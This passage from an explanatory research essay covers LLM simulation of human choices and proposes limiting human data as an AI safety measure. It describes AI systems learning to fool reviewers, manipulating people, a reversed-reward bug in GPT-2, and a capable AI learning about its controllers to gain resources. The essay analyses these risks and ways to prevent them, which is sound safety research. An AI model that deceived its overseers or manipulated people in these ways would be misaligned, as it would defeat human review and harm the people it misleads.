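| Cycle | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

In the cycle game, 47% of people chose 19, which was also the number GPT-4o gave the highest probability. Its top-1 accuracy was therefore as high as possible, but its probabilities still predicted people's choices slightly worse than a uniform guess.

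The researchers next recruited 955 people online to play four new games with smaller numbers. The calibrated mixture's divergence was 53 to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' choices did.

In the broadest test, 4,500 people each played one of 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 possibilities. The games varied in the range of numbers, the payments and the rule for winning the bonus. On average, the calibrated mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. The first ratio corresponds to a log loss about 0.43 nats lower. Random sampling makes this stronger evidence than a few hand-picked games would be, but all the games belong to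 one family.

So few choices could be enough because they were used only to fit the weights of ten prompts. By the k/(2n) formula, fitting nine free numbers to 108 choices adds about 0.04 nats of error. The rest of the knowledge came from the prompts, which described the kinds of reasoning that economists had already found in people, and from GPT-4o, which had learned from human text how to apply them to new rules.

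### Too little variation

Simulated people tend to resemble each other more than real people do. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues measured. One possible cause is post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues in which post-training made models of different families and sizes less like people.

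More personal data partly restores the variation missing from simulated survey answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the human value when the model was given only demographics and 87% when it was given interviews and survey answers.

Low variation can also exaggerate treatment effects, because researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If the simulated standard deviation is 70% of the true value, an otherwise correct effect looks 1.4 times its true size. This explains only a small part of the overestimation in Park and colleagues' five experiments, where demographic simulations typically overestimated effects by a factor of 8.2. Using interviews and survey answers reduced the factor to 4.9. Realistic-looking answers are therefore not enough to validate predicted effects, the point made in the title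 of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

### Stereotyped groups

A simulation may rely on what is typical of a person's group even when it has better information. Peng and colleagues found that their full twins' answers were closer to the demographic simulations' answers, differing by 13% of the scale on average, than to the real people's, where the difference was 25%. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, says studies have also found Republican views harder to simulate than Democratic ones.

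Group information has some use, since groups do differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* tested how well models predict which way groups differ on opinion questions. A specialised model was right 84% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 81%, and a statistical model based on demographics 77%. The harm comes from applying a group difference too strongly to every member.

Richer personal data is again the main remedy, but how well it works depends on the model and the questions. Park and colleagues tested whether simulations agreed more with the person or with a prediction from demographics alone. Simulations based on short self-descriptions agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. The gap in accuracy between political groups also fell from 7.9 points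 to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently people in those groups repeated their own earlier answers.

### Sensitivity to wording

The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, so a researcher who tries enough prompts will usually find one that fits the human data. Manning and Horton give the example of a game in which one person divides $20 with another. A prompt that tells the model to offer between $6 and $9 could match human offers perfectly, but it would make no sense if there were only $5 to divide.

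One demonstration used ten prompts that each told GPT-4o always to pick a particular number. The best mixture of these prompts reproduced the 108 students' choices exactly, but predicted choices in both variants of the game worse than GPT-4o without instructions. Holding out some of the students would not have revealed this failure, because they all played the same game. The proposed remedy is to start with prompts based on a theory of behaviour and test them on a different game before relying on them.

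Wording can also mislead a model in simulated experiments. If one prompt gives a higher price for a product than another does, the model may infer that the product is better, even though the experimenter meant to change only the price. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations when the questions varied between participants, which fits this explanation. However, Park and colleagues tried several prompt variants on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy.

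### Studies already in the training text

A model may reproduce a famous result because it has read about it. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a newly designed one. They also failed to reproduce two other well-known quirks of human choice, and they tended to answer factual questions perfectly, which people did not.

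New experiments are the best safeguard against memorisation, since their results can't be in a model's training data. Manning and Horton's random sample of games and Peng and colleagues' new studies both serve this purpose. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked experiments that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, and found that the correlations remained high. Memorised results therefore can't explain all of the model's success at predicting treatment effects.

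### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can also keep a flawed simulation and use real answers to correct it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies ways to use model predictions other than as substitutes for human answers. One such method is prediction-powered inference, which Manning and Horton credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). To estimate an average, it combines three numbers:

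estimate = H + w · (S_all − S_sample).

H is the average answer of a small random sample of people, and S_sample is the average simulated answer for the same people. S_all is the average simulated answer for a much larger group from the same population, and w is the weight given to the simulation.

Suppose 52% of 100 people support a policy. The simulation predicts 60% support among those 100 people and 62% among 10,000 others. With w = 1, the estimate is 52 + (62 − 60) = 54%. The simulation overestimates support in the sample by 8 points, but if the error is constant, it appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The remaining 2-point difference is evidence that the 100 people happened to be slightly less supportive than the population.

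The benefit depends on how well the simulation distinguishes one person from another. In this example, the 100 human answers alone have a standard error of 5.0 points. If real and simulated answers have a correlation of 0.8, the correction reduces the standard error to about 3.1. If the correlation is only 0.2 and w stays at 1, it rises to 6.3, which is worse than using the human answers alone. A smaller w prevents this. The best w is the correlation times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one.

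With the best weight w and a very large number of simulated answers, combining those answers with a human sample gives the same precision as a human sample 1/(1 − r²) times as large, where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Value of 100 human answers |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (average for Peng and colleagues' twins) | 104 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
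| 0.86 (Park and colleagues' personality predictions) | 384 |

The last row would require interviews and survey answers from everyone in the larger group, which may cost more than asking them the question directly. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

The correction also requires real answers to the exact question being studied, from a random sample of the population. The simulation and the language model behind it must not have learned from these answers. Manning and Horton argue that no one can guarantee this when using existing data with today's language models, but newly collected answers would meet the condition.

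## Whether a limit on human data can work as a safety measure

A limit on human data could probably stop a restricted AI from predicting people in fine detail, but it could not guarantee that the AI stays a poor predictor. A few records can teach a system a human convention, and a system gains some knowledge of people without any records. A limit on training data also does not restrict what the system learns from people once they start using it.

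### The case for AI that does not model people

The idea of such a limit comes from a broader proposal. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged AI safety researchers to put more work into advanced AI that does not model people. They use "human model" to mean a learned model of what people want or approve of, or of how people think and behave.

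Their main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably when the AI knows little about them. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts review the design before it is built. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may produce a bad design that looks good to them.

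Human review could become almost useless if an AI learns to please its reviewers. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 20% of the bad ones, 82% of approved designs are good. If the AI has learned to please reviewers and they approve 80% of its bad designs, only 53% of approved designs are good, compared with 50% before review.

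Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI with no model of people can still produce designs that fool its reviewers. Developers who keep adjusting an AI until its designs pass review are also selecting for such designs. But they select only once per revision, while an AI that models its reviewers can do so for every design.

Their second argument is that a bug can do more harm in an AI that models people accurately. Such an AI needs only a small change to become one that manipulates people, because the same knowledge serves both purposes. A bug that reverses an AI's goal is also more dangerous if the goal concerns people than if it concerns abstract puzzles. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward for a version of the language model GPT-2 during fine-tuning on human ratings. The text stayed fluent because the error also reversed the KL penalty, and the model learned to write the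 sexually explicit text that raters were told to score lowest.

Garrabrant later gave more weight to a third reason, that a ban on modelling people might be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them. Tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings might one day reveal whether it is reasoning about physics or about people, but telling whether its reasoning about people is honest or manipulative would be much harder.

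These arguments support having no human models, but they don't clearly support having only a few. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A limit on human data falls between these two options. An AI with a rough model of people might work out what impresses reviewers but not what they need.

### Objections

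Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objects that such systems would not be competitive. An AI could pursue an enormous number of goals, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of those that remain. Twenty bits would narrow a million possibilities to one. The most useful systems will have many of these bits, and will therefore understand people well. A developer who withholds this information gets a less useful product and may lose to one who provides it. Shah thinks that avoiding human models would matter mainly if one developer had a large lead, or if the world agreed to restrict dangerous AI.

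Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this. They say it is unclear how a system that could prove theorems but knew nothing about human values would lead to a better future. Many tasks are also hard to specify without referring to people, and imitating human thought may be the best way to do some of them.

A strict limit on human data would rule out today's general-purpose language models, which learn from trillions of words of human writing. For now, such a limit could apply only to systems that learn mainly from self-play, simulation or formal problems.

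Shah also argues that how much a system models people depends more on its task than on how developers train it. A marketing system has to model people, while a physics system needs to know little about them. He agrees with steering AI towards tasks like physics, but he sees a drawback in withholding human feedback. If people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, the system learns something about them from those judgments. A strict limit on human data could therefore rule out a kind of oversight that might make the system safer.

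Garrabrant accepts that both approaches have risks. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in ways people can't follow. He wants research on both because neither satisfies him. Shah considers human oversight far more likely to succeed.

Another objection is that any system built by people absorbs some knowledge of them. People choose its tasks, concepts and data, often without noticing their own assumptions. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly argue that puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.

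This is true, but the amount of information matters. Although people invented chess, its rules contain little information about how people blunder, and the best self-play engine in the tests described earlier predicted fewer than half of human moves. The aim is to prevent particular harms such as manipulation, and a system can be safer in that respect without being free of all human influence.

### Three ways to define a human-data budget

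The simplest way to define the limit is by the quantity of data, such as the number of recorded choices, games or hours. An inspector can count these before training starts, but equal quantities can have very different effects.

Suppose a game has 100 equally common situations, each with two equally good actions. In every situation, people follow a convention and choose the same action 95% of the time. A human-blind system doesn't know which action is conventional, so it gives each a probability of 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it knows that people follow conventions 95% of the time.

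| Human data | Recorded choices | Log loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.693 |
| 100 choices from one situation | 100 | 0.688 |
| One choice from each situation | 100 | 0.314 |
| A written list of the 100 conventions | 0 | 0.199 |

A hundred varied choices reduce the log loss about 77 times as much as a hundred choices from one situation. The written list reduces it even more, although it contains no recorded choices and would fit in 13 bytes. A limit based only on the number of records would count the two sets of choices equally and leave out the list.

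The second definition limits the **information** in the data, measured by how much training on the dataset reduces the system's log loss on a fixed set of human actions. This definition handles all four rows correctly, but it has other problems.

One problem with such a limit is that the values of separate datasets don't add up. Suppose half of players always go left and the other half always go right. One dataset describes what each numbered type does, and another lists each person's type number. Neither dataset alone helps to predict what a particular person will do, so each has a value of zero. Together they predict everyone perfectly, which gives them a value of 0.693 nats per choice. An inspector who tested each dataset separately would approve both.

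The value of human data for predicting people depends on the system and the training method. Twenty games by one player help mainly a model that has already learned from many other players, and a better training method might later extract more from the same records. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* notes that some recorded moments are more informative than others, and that a theoretical measure of this exists but nobody can yet calculate it. To measure the value of a dataset, inspectors would have to train a copy of the system on it and test that copy.

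The third definition limits **measured predictive ability**. It requires a system's log loss on human actions to stay above a set level, whether the system learned about people from written lists, combined datasets or any other source.

However, skill alone also improves prediction, as it did for Leela, so a strong enough system might break the limit without any human data. Regulators could avoid this by limiting only how much better a system predicts people than an equally skilled system trained without human data. They would still have to decide which human actions to test, since a model can predict people well in one setting and poorly in another. The test would also measure only the system's current ability, which a little more data might quickly change.

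A budget could combine two of these definitions. Inspectors would enforce a limit on quantity, and tests of predictive ability would show whether the limit was low enough.

### Human information that a count would miss

Knowledge of people can enter a system in several ways without appearing in a count of training records.

- **Theories built into the model.** Formulas of imperfect choice and the theories used for cognitive model priors condense the results of earlier experiments.
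- **Settings tuned on human results.** In the driving experiment, separate human recordings determined when to stop training each anchor.
- **Maps, starting states and physical limits.** The driving experiment's scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and human data also guided its limits on how far a car could move or turn in a tenth of a second.
- **Rules, rewards and tasks designed by people.** *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system whose designers tuned nine separate parts of the reward to get natural driving. Each part reflects what people expect of a driver.
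- **Observation during use.** A system can learn from the people it meets after training ends.

The movement limits show that a headline figure can be far below the full amount of human data used. The researchers checked these limits against almost 11 million recorded movements, equivalent to about 305 hours for a single road user, or around 600 times the 30 minutes in their main result. They used these recordings only to set the ranges for forward movement, sideways movement and turning, which reveal little about how people drive. The 30-minute figure therefore leaves out a real use of human data, though adding the full 305 hours would exaggerate its effect.

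Tuning can also convey only a limited amount of information, because choosing the best of N versions of a system provides at most log₂(N) bits. Bourgin and colleagues tried about 20,000 settings for their network that predicts people's choices between gambles, which gives a maximum of about 14 bits. That would still be enough to specify 14 of the 100 conventions in the example, which would reduce the log loss 14 times as much as a hundred choices from one situation. Repeated testing on people can therefore matter even if no human record enters the training data.

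### Why a limit on training data is incomplete

Developers can control the first four routes before they release a system, but observation during use continues as long as people use the system. Suppose a restricted Hanabi program has learned from 1,000 human games. If 1,000 people then each play one game a day with it, it will be exposed to another 100,000 games in a little over three months. In the Hanabi experiments, about that much data raised an imitation's accuracy from 46% to 67%.

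The program could learn from these games only if it remembered them or its developers trained it on them. But many useful systems need to remember earlier interactions, and developers usually want to improve their products using records of how people use them.

A budget could therefore include rules for use, such as requiring developers to clear the system's memory after each session and keep different users' data separate. This would prevent the system from slowly building a population model, which seems necessary for adapting to an individual from a few games. The system could still learn simple conventions within a session.

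Shah raises a harder problem, which is that a very capable system with goals of its own might want more resources and so have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources. If it learned quickly, leaving human data out of its training would offer little protection. A limit on human data is therefore more plausible as a safety measure for moderately capable systems, or for systems that have little contact with people.

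### What a budget could still achieve

Even an incomplete limit on human data could be useful as one safeguard among several, mainly because outsiders can check it. Inspectors can compare a developer's list of datasets with the training records without interpreting the system's internal workings. This is much easier than checking whether a system intends to deceive anyone, though it depends on the developer disclosing everything.

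A limit on human data could also make it more expensive to build a good predictor of people, though the added cost depends on the domain. Lichess has published billions of chess games, so a developer could break a limit on chess data at almost no cost. Records of private negotiations or of how officials make decisions are much harder to obtain, so a limit on them would be harder to evade.

The strongest reason to expect some benefit from a limit is that detailed prediction often needs large archives of human data, as it did in the driving and Hanabi experiments. A limit of a few thousand records would probably prevent this, but it would leave plenty of data for fitting the precision of choice or learning common conventions.

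Whether limiting human data improves safety depends on what a system must know about people to manipulate them. Deceiving a particular official might require a detailed model of that person, which a limit could keep the system from learning. But getting a poor design past reviewers might only require knowing that they trust long reports with many charts, and a system could learn that even under the limit. The experiments in the earlier sections mostly measured prediction, playing strength or cooperation, so they don't show how much human data a system needs to mislead people.

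### Evidence from filtering dangerous knowledge

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models is a useful comparison because it tests whether a model stays ignorant of a subject that developers leave out of its training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out documents about biological threats with a keyword list and, in some versions, a classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and they resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

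In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model caught up far sooner. They removed medical documents that made up 20% of the training text and trained models with up to about a billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about 1/200,000 of its original training text.

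| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Subject removed | Biological threats | Medicine |
| Test | Answering questions | Predicting medical research text |
| Result of later training | Still resisted after about 300 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model after about 0.1 million |

The two amounts differ by a factor of 3,000, but the results don't necessarily conflict. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many medical facts. Questions about specific facts are a harder test of whether the knowledge has returned. The subjects and models also differ, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

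Predicting human actions may be closer to the easier test, because it rewards learning general habits and conventions, many of which a small amount of data can teach. Predicting a rare blunder or one person's unusual preference is more like recalling a specific fact. If a system kept from human data later got some, it might learn the general habits quickly and the details slowly.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. Knowledge of human behaviour includes both kinds, and it is much harder to filter than the knowledge they targeted. Only about 8% of the documents in their main training set contained enough flagged terms to need a closer look. Nearly everything people write reveals something about how people think, so removing human behaviour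 from a language model's training data would leave very little text.

Filtering also failed to stop models from using information supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. A limit on human data in training leaves the same gap, because a model can still learn about people by observing them during use. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using such passages. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

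Glarou and Jaggi tested a stronger defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In the largest model, this raised the later training needed to catch up from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. In the smallest model, the training needed only tripled.

Developers could use the same method to suppress a system's ability to predict people, but they would have to train it on records of human behaviour, so it would no longer be human-blind. Even the strengthened medical model caught up after training on only about 0.01% as much text as it had originally trained on.

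Records of ordinary human choices are also usually much cheaper to obtain than data on dangerous knowledge, and a system in use collects them automatically. O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning dataset and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that good data may be the main obstacle for someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge.

### A test that could set a threshold

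None of this evidence shows where a limit should be. Researchers could investigate this by giving copies of one strong system increasing amounts of human data and measuring how well each copy predicts and influences people. The driving experiment is a starting point, since it varied the anchor's data while keeping the rewards and the amount of self-play the same. But it did not measure influence or compare different kinds of human data.

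A bargaining game with numerical offers would be a suitable setting for the test. A system can learn to bargain by self-play, people have shared ideas about fair offers, and the system's offers can affect what people do.

1. **Train one strategist.** Researchers train a human-blind system by self-play and save a copy. Every version in the test starts from this copy.
2. **Vary the dose.** Different versions receive 0, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 recorded human choices. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so that luck in choosing the records has less effect on the comparison.
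3. **Vary the kind of data.** One series uses a single choice from each of many people, and another uses many choices from a few people. Others receive starting positions without choices, written findings about how people bargain, or only what they observe during play. Researchers would measure written findings by their length.
4. **Try several training methods.** For each dose, researchers fit a formula of imperfect choice, use anchored search, and fine-tune the whole network. They keep the best result, because a safe limit has to hold against the most effective method. Any human data they use to tune these methods counts towards the dose.
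5. **Measure prediction.** Researchers calculate log loss for new people in familiar situations, for new situations, and for one person's later choices after the system has seen 20 of their earlier ones.
6. **Measure influence.** Before each session, researchers randomly choose an outcome for the system to bring about, such as the person accepting an unequal split. Influence is how much more often the system succeeds than the zero-dose version does with the same instructions. Comparing it with the zero-dose version separates the effect of human data from the effect of bargaining skill.

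Before the test, researchers would also set the largest acceptable improvement on each measure. Suppose the version trained on no human data has a log loss of 1.20, the best model with all the data has 0.80, and the limit is 10% of that gap, or 0.04 nats. If 100 records of varied choices produce this improvement, but it takes 10,000 records of choices from a few people, the budget has to be below 100 records, because an inspector can't assume that a developer will use the less informative kind of data.

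Measuring influence would cost the most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version. Testing five kinds of data at five doses would take about 40,000 people, plus a group for the zero-dose version. Researchers could reduce the cost by measuring prediction for every version and influence only for those near the likely threshold.

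Researchers should then let the versions that passed keep learning during play, and record how many sessions each takes to exceed the limits. Glarou and Jaggi similarly measure how much later training restores medical knowledge. The session counts would give regulators a second number, for how much contact with people a restricted system can have before someone has to reset or retest it.

A system's influence over people might rise with an amount of human data that hardly improves its predictions. Tests of prediction alone would then give false reassurance, and the limit would have to be based on influence. If a page of written findings were enough to push either prediction or influence past its limit, capping the number of records could not work as a safety measure in that game. Any threshold would also apply only to the system, game and training methods tested, so researchers would have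 to repeat the test as systems and methods improved.
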